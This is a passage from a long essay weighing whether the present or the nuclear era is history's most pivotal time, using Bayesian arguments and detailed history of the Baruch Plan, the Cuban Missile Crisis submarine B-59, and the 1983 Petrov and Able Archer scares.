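Some arguments for the hinge claim would be circular. Someone might say that AI will probably transform the world within decades because we live at such a momentous time, and that the time is momentous because AI will transform the world. These beliefs support each other without any facts behind them. Avoiding this circularity requires evidence about AI that would still count if we had no opinion about our place in history.

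Counting the same fact twice is an easier mistake to miss. Suppose that rapid progress in AI is three times as likely if a transition is coming as if one is not, and a forecaster has already used that progress to raise the probability of a transition from 10% to 25%. If the forecaster then cites the same progress as a further sign that the times are exceptional, and triples the odds again, the probability rises to 50%. The extra 25 percentage points come only from counting the progress twice. A reader makes the same mistake by treating forecasts from twenty people as twenty pieces of evidence when they all rest on one person's argument.

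Changing a definition can also make a claim seem better supported than it is. If "transition" first means a burst of economic growth, the 10% may be well supported, but the burst might not settle anything permanently. If the word later means an event that determines the whole future, a transition is decisive by definition, but the 10% no longer has the same support. Using the growth-based probability with the stronger definition gives a decisive transition a 10% chance instead of 5%.

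Sceptics can also argue in a circle, by dismissing a forecast because the present is an ordinary time when their only reason for calling it ordinary is that the forecast event won't happen. DeBoer avoids this when he relies on his count of years, which doesn't depend on any view about AI. He can fairly use that count against a forecast, but the forecaster may still question whether years are the right thing to count.

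Believing that we live at a turning point can also help bring one about. *Interpretation & History* argues that historians should pay attention to what communities regard as turning points, and gives the example of Martin Luther King Jr., who drew on the biblical story of the Exodus to inspire his campaign. If many governments came to believe that AI would decide humanity's future and acted on that belief, it would help cause whatever followed. This isn't circular, because the belief has real effects, though they might be quite different from what the believers expect.

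### How strong the evidence has to be

MacAskill accepts that evidence can overcome a low prior, but he calculated that going from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. The calculation is easiest with odds:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

The prior odds are 1 to 99,999,999 and the posterior odds are 1 to 9. Dividing the second by the first gives about 11 million, which he rounds down. (His footnote defines the Bayes factor as the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, divided by the probability of its negation given the evidence. That is the posterior odds, which here are only one-ninth, so his figure of 10 million makes sense only with the standard definition.)

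The randomised trial that he uses for comparison, with a p-value of 0.05 and a Bayes factor of about 3, would raise the prior only to 3 in 100 million. But the comparison makes the task sound harder than it is, because the Bayes factors of independent evidence multiply. Fifteen independent trials with a factor of 3 each together give a factor of about 14 million. The arguments for the hinge are far from independent, and fifteen good trials are a lot of evidence, but not an impossible amount to gather.

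A single observation, such as the newborn baby's view of the Hollywood sign in Alexander's example, can be much stronger evidence than a trial. He gave no Bayes factor, so the one here is based on invented numbers. If one in 100 Los Angeles newborns can see the sign, and one in 100 million newborns elsewhere sees something that looks just like it, such as a replica on a film set, the Bayes factor is a million. That raises Alexander's prior that the baby is in Los Angeles from 0.05% (odds of 1 to 1,999) to about 99.8% (500 to 1).

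The sign is such good evidence because almost nobody outside Los Angeles sees it. It hardly matters that most babies in Los Angeles don't see it either. One look at a dealt pack of cards can overcome a prior of 1 in 10^68 for the same reason. If the cards were in some other order, a careless observer might misread them, but would almost never misread them as this particular order.

Evidence can therefore overcome a tiny prior if it would hardly ever appear when the claim is false. Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes evidence that is about 11 million times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. A lottery result in a newspaper can meet that standard, because misprints are rare and would seldom happen to match your ticket. A friend's phone call about your win falls far short if one friend in a hundred would make the call as a joke. Plausible arguments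 about the future are more like the phone call, because people often produce them for claims that turn out to be false.

The case for the hinge also rests on plain facts, which can be strong evidence, as MacAskill's concession about economic growth shows. Suppose that people will live on Earth for another 10 million centuries, so the prior probability that ours is the most influential is 1 in 10 million. MacAskill says that fast growth can last for at most about 10,000 years, or 100 centuries. If ours is not the most influential century, the chance of finding ourselves in one of those 100 is about 1 in 100,000. If it is, we can assume that the chance is at least 10%. A 10% chance gives a Bayes factor of 10,000, which raises the probability that ours is the most influential century from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 1,000.

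So a fact that nobody disputes already provides most of the evidence MacAskill asks for. Like a Hollywood sign visible from 100 different hospitals, it narrows the possibilities enormously without showing which century is the most important. Getting from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 requires a further factor of about 110, roughly what MacAskill describes as decisive evidence. That is demanding, but far less than 10 million. The evidence must also distinguish this century from the others in the same period of growth.

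### What AI adds

AI is the obvious candidate for such an event. MacAskill complained that the arguments about it were informal and drew on neither data nor trends. That is less true now of the claim that very capable AI is coming, because researchers can test working systems and measure how fast they improve, but it is still largely true of the claim that AI would settle the future permanently. A better score on a mathematics test shows what machines can do, but it is almost no evidence about whether the values of those who control them would last for a billion years. Karnofsky estimates at least a 25% chance that this is the most important century for all intelligent life, assuming that it produces AI that can advance science and technology. Someone who became certain that such AI is coming this century would still have to rely on that estimate, or on another estimate of the same probability.

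The American productivity figures for 2026 are mixed, and they are weak evidence about the century as a whole. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an unmistakable boom by now was 5% if AI is going to transform the economy by 2100, and 1% if it isn't. Seeing no boom then lowers a 10% forecast of transformation only to about 9.6%. If the forecast is for a transformation within three years, the chance of a visible boom by now should perhaps have been 60% rather than 5%, and seeing none lowers 10% to a little over 4%. DeBoer's evidence of normality is therefore a good reply to people who expect a transformation very soon, but not to those who expect one at some point in their children's lives.

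Forecasts about AI can't get around these limits, because they summarise present evidence and are only as good as that evidence and the forecaster's judgement. Still, AI could plausibly supply part of the missing factor. Suppose that, if the most influential century falls within our 10,000 years of fast growth, there is a 20% chance that it is the one in which people first build machines that can outthink them. If they first do so this century, the probability that ours is the most influential rises from 0.1% to 2%, which is 20% of MacAskill's 10%. If there is only an even chance that they build such machines this century, the probability is about 1%, the top of the range that MacAskill gave in 2019. Higher estimates are possible, but they require more confidence that AI is the decisive technology than the measurements of AI systems provide.

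### Nuclear annihilation did not happen either

Critics who consider the decades after 1945 the most important time weaken their own case if they refuse to count events that haven't happened. The United States destroyed two Japanese cities with atomic bombs in 1945, but people who call the Cold War the most dangerous time in history mostly have in mind a war that never took place. A rule that excludes an AI catastrophe because it hasn't happened would exclude that war too.

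Alexander relies on this kind of evidence when he says that humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in 1983, when a Soviet officer judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. He allows that the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 may have been worse. Like the crack in the dam, the alarm and the crisis were real events that matter because of what might have followed, although we now know that the disaster did not happen.

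Humanity's survival doesn't show that the Cold War was safe, just as getting through a red light unharmed doesn't show that it was safe to go. But because humanity survived, the Cold War can't have been the time when it lost its future. It could have been the time when humanity saved its future, but to show this, a historian has to argue that things would otherwise have gone very differently. Even an Ideal Chronicler who wrote until the end of time couldn't settle that, because the Chronicler records only what happens.

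A defender of the nuclear era can correctly reply that the weapons existed, while the feared AI does not. This affects the probability, because an AI catastrophe requires somebody to build the machine and the machine then to cause a disaster, whereas the nuclear powers had already built their arsenals by the 1960s. But having completed one step doesn't guarantee a higher overall probability. Suppose, for illustration, that an all-out nuclear war had a 20% chance of happening, and that such a war had a 2% chance of permanently destroying humanity's future. The combined risk would be 0.4%. If a technology that doesn't exist yet had a 10% chance of being built and then a 10% chance of destroying that future, the combined risk would be 1%.

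The weapons that existed may not have been able to do what people feared. Parfit thought a nuclear war probably could not end human history. MacAskill notes that scientists only developed the idea of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks out sunlight, in the 1980s. So for most of the Cold War, people had the bombs but lacked one of the main concepts for judging how dangerous they were, much as Darwin stood among the glacial boulders without recognising them.

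The reply is stronger as a point about the quality of the evidence. Physicists could measure the power of a warhead, and governments could count the missiles. MacAskill asks for arguments based on well-understood physical mechanisms, and the case for nuclear danger rests partly on these. The case for an AI takeover depends much more on reasoning about machines that nobody has observed. People can therefore be more confident in an estimate of nuclear danger, whether high or low.

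But the prospect of a technology can be evidence before the technology exists. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a new kind of extremely powerful bomb might be possible. Nobody tested one until July 1945, but physicists had discovered nuclear fission a few months before the letter and understood what it might lead to. A rule that counted only existing weapons would have excluded that evidence. AI in 2026 is more like the bomb in 1939 than like the clerk who expects to run the company, because working systems exist and people disagree about what they will lead to. The bomb was eventually built, but many other warnings were about things that never arrived, so the 1939 case shows that such evidence can be good without showing that it usually is.

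The rule against using unrealised events as evidence does not affect one argument for the importance of the mid-twentieth century. The refrigerators, vaccines and electric lights in deBoer's comparison all existed, so anyone who measures importance by the scale of change can count them. But anyone who ranks the Cold War above the present because of its danger has to estimate how likely a nuclear war was and how much it would have destroyed.

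## The case for the nuclear era as the most important time

Anyone who ranks the decades after 1945 above the present has to show that something unprecedented happened then. Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that the Agricultural, Scientific and Industrial Revolutions each made human power grow faster, and that this growth led to a fourth transition, in which humans became able to destroy themselves for the first time but their wisdom had not kept up. He thinks this transition is at least as significant as the other three. He dates it to 16 July 1945, when the United States set off the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert, in a test called Trinity (Raines, *How to avoid extinction*, 2020).

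The atomic bomb was the first weapon to release energy from the nucleus of the atom. Ordinary explosives release energy from the chemical bonds between atoms. The Hiroshima bomb weighed four tons and exploded with the force of 12,500 tons of TNT, although only about a gram of its matter turned into energy, according to the American journalist Jonathan Schell in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982).

### Human-made and natural risks

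Ord compares this new danger with natural ones, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. Humans have survived those for about 2,000 centuries, which he takes as strong evidence that the risk from them is small, according to the University of Oxford's *We're all playing Russian roulette*. If natural disasters had a 1% chance of wiping out humanity each century, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would be about 1 in 500 million. At 0.1% a century, it would be 14%.

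The fossil record suggests a natural extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 or less per century. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, or 10,000 centuries, and *Homo erectus* lasted almost two million years. This evidence includes species that died out, so it helps answer a sceptic who could object that only a species that survived can estimate the risk from its own history.

The same method provides almost no information about the risk from nuclear weapons, because they have existed for only 81 years. If they carried a 20% risk of extinction per century, humanity would still have had an 83% chance of surviving until now. Estimates of the nuclear risk therefore depend on judgement. Ord puts the chance that nuclear war permanently destroys humanity's potential in the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks combined.

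Nobody can check the first of those figures, but Ord's comparison doesn't depend on its accuracy. If there is a 1% chance of an all-out nuclear war in a century, and a 1% chance that such a war would cause human extinction, the nuclear risk already equals the natural one. Someone who thinks extinction from nuclear war is very unlikely can still agree that human-made risk overtook natural risk sometime after 1945.

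People learned to build atomic bombs by 1945, but it probably took them another ten or fifteen years to build enough to end civilisation. The United States had only 13 at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). American aircraft had burned more than sixty Japanese cities with ordinary incendiaries in 1945, so 13 atomic bombs were nowhere near enough to end civilisation. By 1959 there were more than 10,000 nuclear weapons. In 1982 Schell counted about 50,000, with the combined power of 1.6 million Hiroshima bombs.

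The Trinity test of 16 July 1945 has another claim to importance, because some scientists had speculated that the explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere or the hydrogen in the oceans and kill nearly everything on Earth, according to The Irish Times. Physicists had calculated that it wouldn't, but when James Conant, the president of Harvard, saw the fireball, his first thought was that it had. We now know that there was no such risk. Whether the test was dangerous therefore depends on whether we judge it by what people knew then or by what we know now. Mogensen found the same difficulty in MacAskill's treatment of the hunter-gatherer.

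### Average odds and a missing wing

The reader who compared deBoer to a complacent airline passenger had this change in mind. The reader wrote that airliners crash on about one departure in ten million, but that this figure is no comfort when "a wing just came off".

The crash rate is still correct as an average over all flights, but it isn't the chance that this flight will crash. Averaging over all of human history hides a recent danger in the same way. If nuclear weapons had carried a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of destroying civilisation since 1945, the average annual risk over our species' 250,000 years would be about 1 in 30 million.

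The analogy exaggerates the danger, since a plane that loses a wing crashes within minutes and this one has been flying for 81 years. A cracked wing would be a fairer comparison, because it makes a crash more likely but not certain. The passenger is right to be frightened, but the damage dates from the middle of the last century, and the reader expected the twentieth century to be the one that stands out in future histories.

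Alexander's check on deBoer's odds has the same strength and the same limit. His candidate for humanity's closest approach to destroying itself, the false alarm of 1983, came only 41 years before he wrote about it on Astral Codex Ten. If the closest approach had been equally likely to come in any of the past 300,000 years, the chance of its being so recent would have been about 1 in 7,300. With the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 instead, the chance is about 1 in 4,800. (He dismisses an older candidate, the Toba supervolcano, as overrated. It erupted about 74,000 years ago, and in any case nobody caused it.)

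If only people with nuclear weapons can come close to destroying themselves, and every year since 1945 has been equally dangerous, the chance that the closest call came in the last 41 of those 79 years is about 52%. Alexander's observation is about 3,800 times as likely under these assumptions as it would be if the years before 1945 were just as dangerous. This is very strong evidence that technological dangers cluster in recent times, though deBoer would probably agree that prehistoric people couldn't destroy the world.

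The check doesn't show that 2024 was more important than 1962. Alexander says it makes little difference which crisis was worse, since 60 years ago is almost as recent as 40. That is true if the question is whether the modern period is unusual. But deBoer was born after 1962, so if the missile crisis was the closest call, it fell outside the lifetime that Alexander was defending as special. The early date of either crisis also doesn't show that the danger has since declined. If every year from 1945 to 2024 was equally dangerous, the worst moment had about an even chance of coming before 1984.

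In his *Book Review* of *The Precipice*, Alexander says Ord sees the 1900s and 2000s as one long Cuban Missile Crisis. Ord doesn't single out the Cold War, and on this view the most important period so far began in 1945 and hasn't ended.

### What people said at the time

The idea that humans might exterminate themselves is older than the means to do it. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* traces the fear of self-improving machines to Samuel Butler in 1863, and suggests that H. G. Wells was the first to discuss atomic weapons as a threat to humanity's survival, in *The World Set Free* (1914). After Hiroshima, the subject moved from fiction to newspapers almost at once. The American editor Norman Cousins published "Modern Man Is Obsolete" on 18 August 1945, nine days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Arms Control Wonk (2017) still describes the essay as required reading. Cousins argued that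 separate nations could no longer keep their people safe and that only a world government could.

By 1955 the United States had tested hydrogen bombs, and the warnings had become more specific. In the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other scholars wrote that the public still imagined a nuclear war as the loss of some cities. They thought the world might recover within a few centuries if everybody in London, New York and Moscow died. They were more afraid of radioactive dust, which had recently fallen on a Japanese fishing boat far from an American test in the Pacific. Nobody knew how far such dust might spread, and they warned that a war with many hydrogen bombs might end the human race.

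The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped design the Nagasaki bomb, gave a different reason in "Can We Survive Technology?", published the same year. He argued that industrial societies had always coped with more powerful machines by spreading them over a larger area, but that this was no longer possible because the effects of the newest technologies already spanned the Earth. He expected the resulting crisis to get much worse by 1980. He thought nuclear weapons were only one of its causes. He also worried that governments would learn to control the climate and use it against each other, and he saw no way to ban dangerous technologies without losing useful ones.

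In *The Atom Bomb and the Future of Man* (1958), the German philosopher Karl Jaspers warned that the bomb could end human life and that totalitarian government could end any life worth living. He feared that people might escape one threat only by accepting the other. The totalitarian threat resembles what MacAskill calls value lock-in, so Jaspers had already combined the two worldviews that MacAskill would describe sixty years later.

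Political leaders used equally strong language. Schell quotes President Eisenhower, who wrote in 1956 that the human race must accept that the era of armaments was over "or die". He also quotes a warning in a 1981 Soviet government booklet that a nuclear war might destroy all mankind. But he complains that leaders on both sides moved loosely between four different disasters: the destruction of the countries at war, of civilisation, of the human species, and of all life on Earth. The differences matter enormously for the hinge claim, because the first disaster would be the worst event in history but could still leave humanity with nearly all of its future ahead of it.

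These writers show what informed people believed, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The signatories of 1955 relied mainly on fallout, Schell emphasised damage to the ozone layer, and from 1983 scientists discussed nuclear winter. If people keep reaching the same conclusion as their reasons change, they may have found a danger with several causes, or they may have started from the conclusion. We can tell which only by examining the science.

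Schell's observations count against MacAskill's view that people overrate their own time because it is so vivid to them. Schell saw hundreds of millions of people who acknowledged an immediate threat to their existence and hardly thought about it. He explained that a nuclear war lay wholly in the future, so people could choose whether to think about it, and they felt better when they stopped.

### Anders and the age that cannot end

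In "Theses for the Atomic Age", which appeared in English in 1962, the German-born philosopher Günther Anders argued that a new age had begun on the day of Hiroshima and that it must be the last. He defined the age by humanity's ability to extinguish itself. Even if people dismantled every bomb, they would still know how to make one, and a government at war could always start again. The possibility of self-extinction, and therefore the age, will last as long as there are people.

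This would make 1945 the most important boundary in history, but it would not make the Cold War the most important time. If the danger is permanent and roughly constant, no decade stands out. A 1% risk of extinction every ten years would more likely than not end humanity within about 700 years, but people in each of those decades would face the same risk. A time of perils, by contrast, has to end, and Ord thinks ours will. He calls the present level of risk unsustainable and expects humanity either to bring it under control within a few centuries or to lose its future.

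Anders is right that people are unlikely to forget how to build a bomb, but the risk of extinction could still fall over time. If the chance of extinction were 1% in the first decade and halved in every decade after that, it would never reach zero, yet the total risk over all future time would be less than 2%. Besides knowledge, a country needs uranium and large factories to build a bomb, and other countries can watch both.

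### The American monopoly

Those materials were the basis of the most ambitious attempt to control the bomb. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic weapons. The danger of extinction was still small because there were so few weapons, but leverage may have been at its highest, because a single agreement might have prevented the arms race that made the danger large.

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr saw this opportunity before anyone had built a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe recount that in 1944 he urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and negotiate over how to control it. Neither took his advice. That September, two of Roosevelt's science advisers warned that other countries could catch up within four years.

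In March 1946 a group of experts that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer produced the first detailed plan, known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. They wanted a new international authority to own all uranium mines and bomb-grade plants and to do all the dangerous work itself, because they didn't believe that inspectors could keep watch on countries that ran their own. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if the agreement broke down and governments seized whatever was on their soil, no country would have a decisive head start. Countries could still run their own power stations, using fuel that the authority had treated in a way the experts wrongly thought would make it useless for bombs. The Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the experts relied on openness and cooperation rather than on immediate punishment.

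President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Baruch had made the plan much tougher on the Soviet Union, and five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with a very different one.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
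|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The authority owns them | Private firms may run them under supervision | No international ownership |
| American bombs | Handed over in the last stage | Handed over in the last stage, after a survey of Soviet resources in the first | Destroyed within three months |
| Countries that cheat | Others notice early and respond | Swift punishment, with no veto | Each country punishes its own offenders, and the veto remains |

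Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have disclosed its uranium deposits while the Americans went on making bombs, and the Americans could then have walked away. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining chips were the secrecy of its uranium and of its research, and that Baruch wanted it to give up both at the start. Gromyko wanted the United States to disarm first. According to OSTI's *International control*, he would not discuss how to make sure everyone kept the agreement until it had.

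Baruch spent much of his effort trying to abolish the veto, though critics at the time thought the veto hardly mattered. If a great power broke the agreement, the only serious remedy was war, and a UN vote could not prevent that. In December 1946 ten of the commission's twelve members supported his proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

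### Whether a different outcome was within reach

Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, had expected the atomic bomb to be a "master card" in dealing with the Soviet Union. He changed his mind after Hiroshima and, with Dean Acheson of the State Department, sought international control of the bomb. *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (2020) argues that the two countries might well have reached an agreement if the United States had followed Stimson and Acheson's approach.

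Zaidi and Dafoe are much more pessimistic. They call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had more than enough causes. The hardest to remove was a conflict between openness and security. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown American bombers where to find Soviet factories. Better diplomacy could not have solved that problem. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945 or a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status.

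Many American officials also saw little need for a deal, because they expected to stay ahead for years. One American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, compared Soviet and American industry to an oxcart and an automobile. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The Soviet records mostly support the pessimists. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal by his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for permanent international inspection, but the Wilson Center cautions that this doesn't show he thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. In August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and it made sense for him to look reasonable while his scientists worked. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up a bomb of his own. The Carnegie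 Endowment (2005) adds that Truman and Baruch would not compromise either.

Stimson's approach would have been less provocative than Baruch's, but it too came after Stalin had made his decision. Bohr's came early enough, and Soviet spies were already reporting on the project, so telling Stalin about it would have given away less than Churchill and Roosevelt feared. Bohr's approach may be the best case for a missed opportunity, but Stalin would still have had to trust an offer to share the most powerful weapon in the world.

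How much leverage people had in 1946 depends mostly on who is right in this dispute. If nuclear weapons were going to create a 0.4% risk of destroying humanity's future, and an agreement would have halved it, then a well-run campaign that raised the chance of an agreement by half a percentage point would have reduced the total risk by 1 in 100,000. For a civilisation that could last another million centuries, that reduction is worth ten centuries in expectation. Someone who blames Baruch's clumsiness might think the campaign could have raised the chance by ten points, which would have made it worth twenty times as much.

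### The argument for attacking first

Several American generals and a number of writers wanted to use force against the Soviet Union while America still had a monopoly on the bomb. Russell himself called on the United States to threaten war, less than ten years before his manifesto with Einstein. One listener remembered him going further in a speech. As the listener recalled it, Russell argued that the two powers would sooner or later fight a far worse war once both had the bomb, and that America could prevent this only by attacking before the Soviet Union had one.

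Li Si gave the ruler of Qin the same argument, that the chance existed now and would never return. Zaidi and Dafoe report rough estimates that a general war would have killed millions of Soviet citizens and perhaps millions among America's allies. The war might also have failed, because American planners had few bombs and did not know where the Soviet facilities were. In the 77 years since the Soviet test, the war that Russell considered inevitable has not happened. He may have been right that the late 1940s were a turning point, but following his advice would have been catastrophic. MacAskill counts knowledge as part of leverage because even very influential people can't do much good if they are badly wrong about what to do.

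### Few people could act

Even if the monopoly was a real opportunity, hardly anyone could have used it. Stalin alone decided Soviet atomic policy. Truman and a small circle of officials decided American policy, and Congress limited what they could offer. Bohr, one of the most famous scientists alive, spoke to two of the three most powerful leaders in the world and achieved nothing. An ordinary citizen with some money would presumably have done no better.

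A period can be pivotal without making most of the people who live in it influential. Of the billions of people alive in the late 1940s, perhaps a few dozen had any real influence over decisions about the bomb. Those few may well rank among the most influential people in history, but it doesn't follow that a typical altruist would have done more good with the same resources in 1946 than in 2026.

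Campaigners had some influence. American atomic scientists organised themselves within months of Hiroshima, and their support helped the Acheson–Lilienthal Report get attention. They might have helped it more if they hadn't spent much of 1946 fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy at home. Later, Cousins chaired SANE, a citizens' group that opposed nuclear testing. Arms Control Wonk credits such pressure with helping to bring about the 1963 treaty in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere.

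### Institutions and norms

That treaty suggests another objection, that the period's most lasting results may be its institutions and habits rather than its weapons. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. The UN dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952, but a much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, followed in 1957, as *You need to know about the Baruch plan* recounts. The agency still inspects nuclear facilities, and the Security Council veto that Baruch tried to limit is still in force.

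Some of these institutions were not a result of the bomb. Governments signed the United Nations Charter in June 1945, three weeks before the Trinity nuclear test, and had agreed on the postwar financial system at Bretton Woods a year earlier. They were responding to two world wars and a depression. If the 1940s were important because of the postwar order, they could have been almost as important without nuclear weapons.

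The norm against using nuclear weapons may have saved more lives than any agreement in 1946 could have. Officials, soldiers and protesters built it up over decades rather than at a single decisive moment, and each government that chose not to use the bomb made the next refusal a little easier. The norm could also end in an afternoon, so its importance to the long-run future depends on people alive now and people not yet born.

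## How close the Cold War came to nuclear annihilation

The risk that the Cold War would end humanity's future was the chance of a nuclear war multiplied by the chance that such a war would have killed everyone or left survivors who never recovered. The near misses of 1962 and 1983 are evidence only about the chance of war.

### October 1962

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed missile sites that the Soviet Union was building in Cuba. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October. On the 27th a Soviet crew shot down an American plane over the island, and several of Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the sites. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

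Kennedy's advisers did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba also had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion, or that Soviet submarines were carrying nuclear torpedoes. Four submarines had left the Kola Bay on 1 October, each with one of these torpedoes, according to the National Security Archive (2022), a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified documents. On 27 October American ships trapped one of the submarines, B-59, near Cuba.

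Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept team, described the next few hours in *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, which the National Security Archive published in translation. The batteries were nearly flat, the temperature was 45 to 50°C in most compartments, and men were fainting from the bad air. The Americans were dropping practice depth charges to signal the submarine to surface, but the crew thought they were under attack. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow by radio. After about four hours, he lost his temper, shouted that war might already have started, and ordered an officer to prepare the nuclear torpedo. He then consulted the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and decided to surface instead.

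Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other three submarines, gave a different version in 2012. He said Savitsky called for the torpedo after B-59 had surfaced, when American planes and searchlights startled him on the conning tower. Savitsky ordered an urgent dive, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and called the captain back. Savitsky's call for the torpedo never reached the officer in charge of it.

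Neither man saw the whole episode, since Ketov was not on B-59 and Orlov was not on the conning tower. Arkhipov was on the tower, but in his only known public statement about that night, a talk in 1997, he never said that Savitsky had asked for the nuclear torpedo. He also accused the journalist who had published Orlov's story of trying to discredit the Soviet navy. But he described aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres overhead and firing more than 300 shells, and said that a captain could instinctively have ordered a dive and then assumed he was at war. Arkhipov wanted to protect his colleagues, so the story is more credible because he admitted even this much. The National Security Archive reports that two more officers from B-59 have confirmed that Savitsky ordered the dive and called for the torpedo, although neither witnessed the exchange on the tower.

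The submariners mostly agree that Savitsky, an exhausted captain cut off from his superiors, called for a nuclear weapon, but they disagree about how far the order got. In Orlov's account, Savitsky calmed down and consulted two colleagues. In Ketov's, a man on a stairway delayed Savitsky long enough to prevent a launch. This suggests that luck mattered more, but Ketov also says the order stopped before anybody could prepare the torpedo.

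If Savitsky had fired, he might have destroyed several American ships. Nobody knows whether Kennedy would then have attacked the Soviet Union, so B-59 was more likely to fire its torpedo than to start a nuclear war.

### Autumn 1983

US-Soviet relations were again very bad in the autumn of 1983. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. The United States was about to station new missiles in Western Europe, and a Soviet general compared them to a cocked pistol at Moscow's temple.

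On 26 September the year-old Soviet satellite warning system indicated that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, had at most 25 minutes to judge the alarm before the missiles would land. He correctly reported that it was false. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander made this his first choice for humanity's closest call.

Others above Petrov could still have prevented a war. The system had already sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, and at least three higher command centres would have assessed it before the political leaders decided anything. Specialists disagree about what those leaders might have done. On one view, the Soviet Union planned to absorb an attack before retaliating, so the General Staff would at most have sent a preliminary command that made retaliation possible, and nobody would have launched a missile until nuclear weapons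 exploded on Soviet soil. The National Security Archive (2025), however, cites a CIA study as evidence that Soviet doctrine provided for launching on warning.

The General Staff accepted Petrov's judgement immediately. The historian Simon Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Soviet commanders who really expected an American attack would have been much slower to dismiss the first sign of one. Their quick dismissal could also mean that they distrusted their own satellites, and Miles himself notes how little confidence they had in their technology. Either way, the false alarm was less likely to lead to war than the popular story suggests.

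Miles's main subject is Able Archer, a NATO exercise in early November 1983. Officers practised the procedures for moving from conventional to nuclear war, using a scenario in which Soviet troops had invaded West Germany. Many historians have written that Soviet leaders mistook the exercise for cover for a real attack and considered striking first. Miles looked for signs of this in the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies and found almost none:

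- **Advance knowledge.** East German officers knew the script beforehand, including the five days of simulated nuclear strikes, and wrote that it did not reflect NATO's real intentions. A well-placed East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war.
- **No discussion at the top.** The Politburo, which would have had to approve a first strike, discussed only domestic matters at its first meeting after the exercise. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, said the subject never came up.
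- **The timing of the alert.** Some Soviet and allied forces did raise their readiness, but they lowered it on 9 November, the day on which the NATO officers began to simulate using nuclear weapons.

The case on the other side comes mostly from American intelligence. Leonard Perroots, an air force intelligence officer in Europe at the time, later wrote that Soviet air units had begun preparing for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. When his commander asked whether American forces should raise their own readiness, Perroots advised him to wait and watch. He admitted, in a passage held by the National Security Archive, that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known what he later found out. In 1990 a presidential advisory board, after more than 75 interviews, concluded that some Soviet forces appeared to have been preparing to pre-empt or counterattack a NATO strike. A CIA study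 reached no firm conclusion about how far the wider war scare of the early 1980s was real fear and how far Soviet agencies had created or exploited it.

The two sets of evidence concern different people, so both could be largely right. Miles has good evidence that the men who could have ordered a nuclear war did not expect one. Perroots worried about the commanders below them. If he had advised an American alert, Soviet units might have responded with a larger one, and each side would have had more reason to fear the other. That was a real danger, but several more things would have had to go wrong before anyone launched a missile.

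Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington during the crises of 1962 and 1983, thought that 1962 was the only time in the Cold War when the two countries might really have fought. Viktor Esin, a Soviet general who was in Cuba in 1962 and in Moscow in 1983, agreed. Their judgment fits the other evidence, since in 1962 the two countries' forces were in contact, men were shooting, and both governments were considering military action.

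### Putting a probability on war

People in the same meetings in 1962 judged the risk of war very differently. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's adviser and speechwriter, recalled that the president had put the chance of the Soviets going all the way to war at "between one out of three and even". McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, later thought the risk of nuclear escalation might have been as high as 1 in 100. The estimates concern slightly different events, since a war could have begun without nuclear weapons, but that hardly explains a more than thirtyfold gap.

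The peaceful outcome does little to show whether Kennedy's or Bundy's estimate was right. The chance of avoiding war was between 50% and 67% by Kennedy's estimate and 99% by Bundy's, so peace was at most twice as probable on Bundy's estimate as on Kennedy's.

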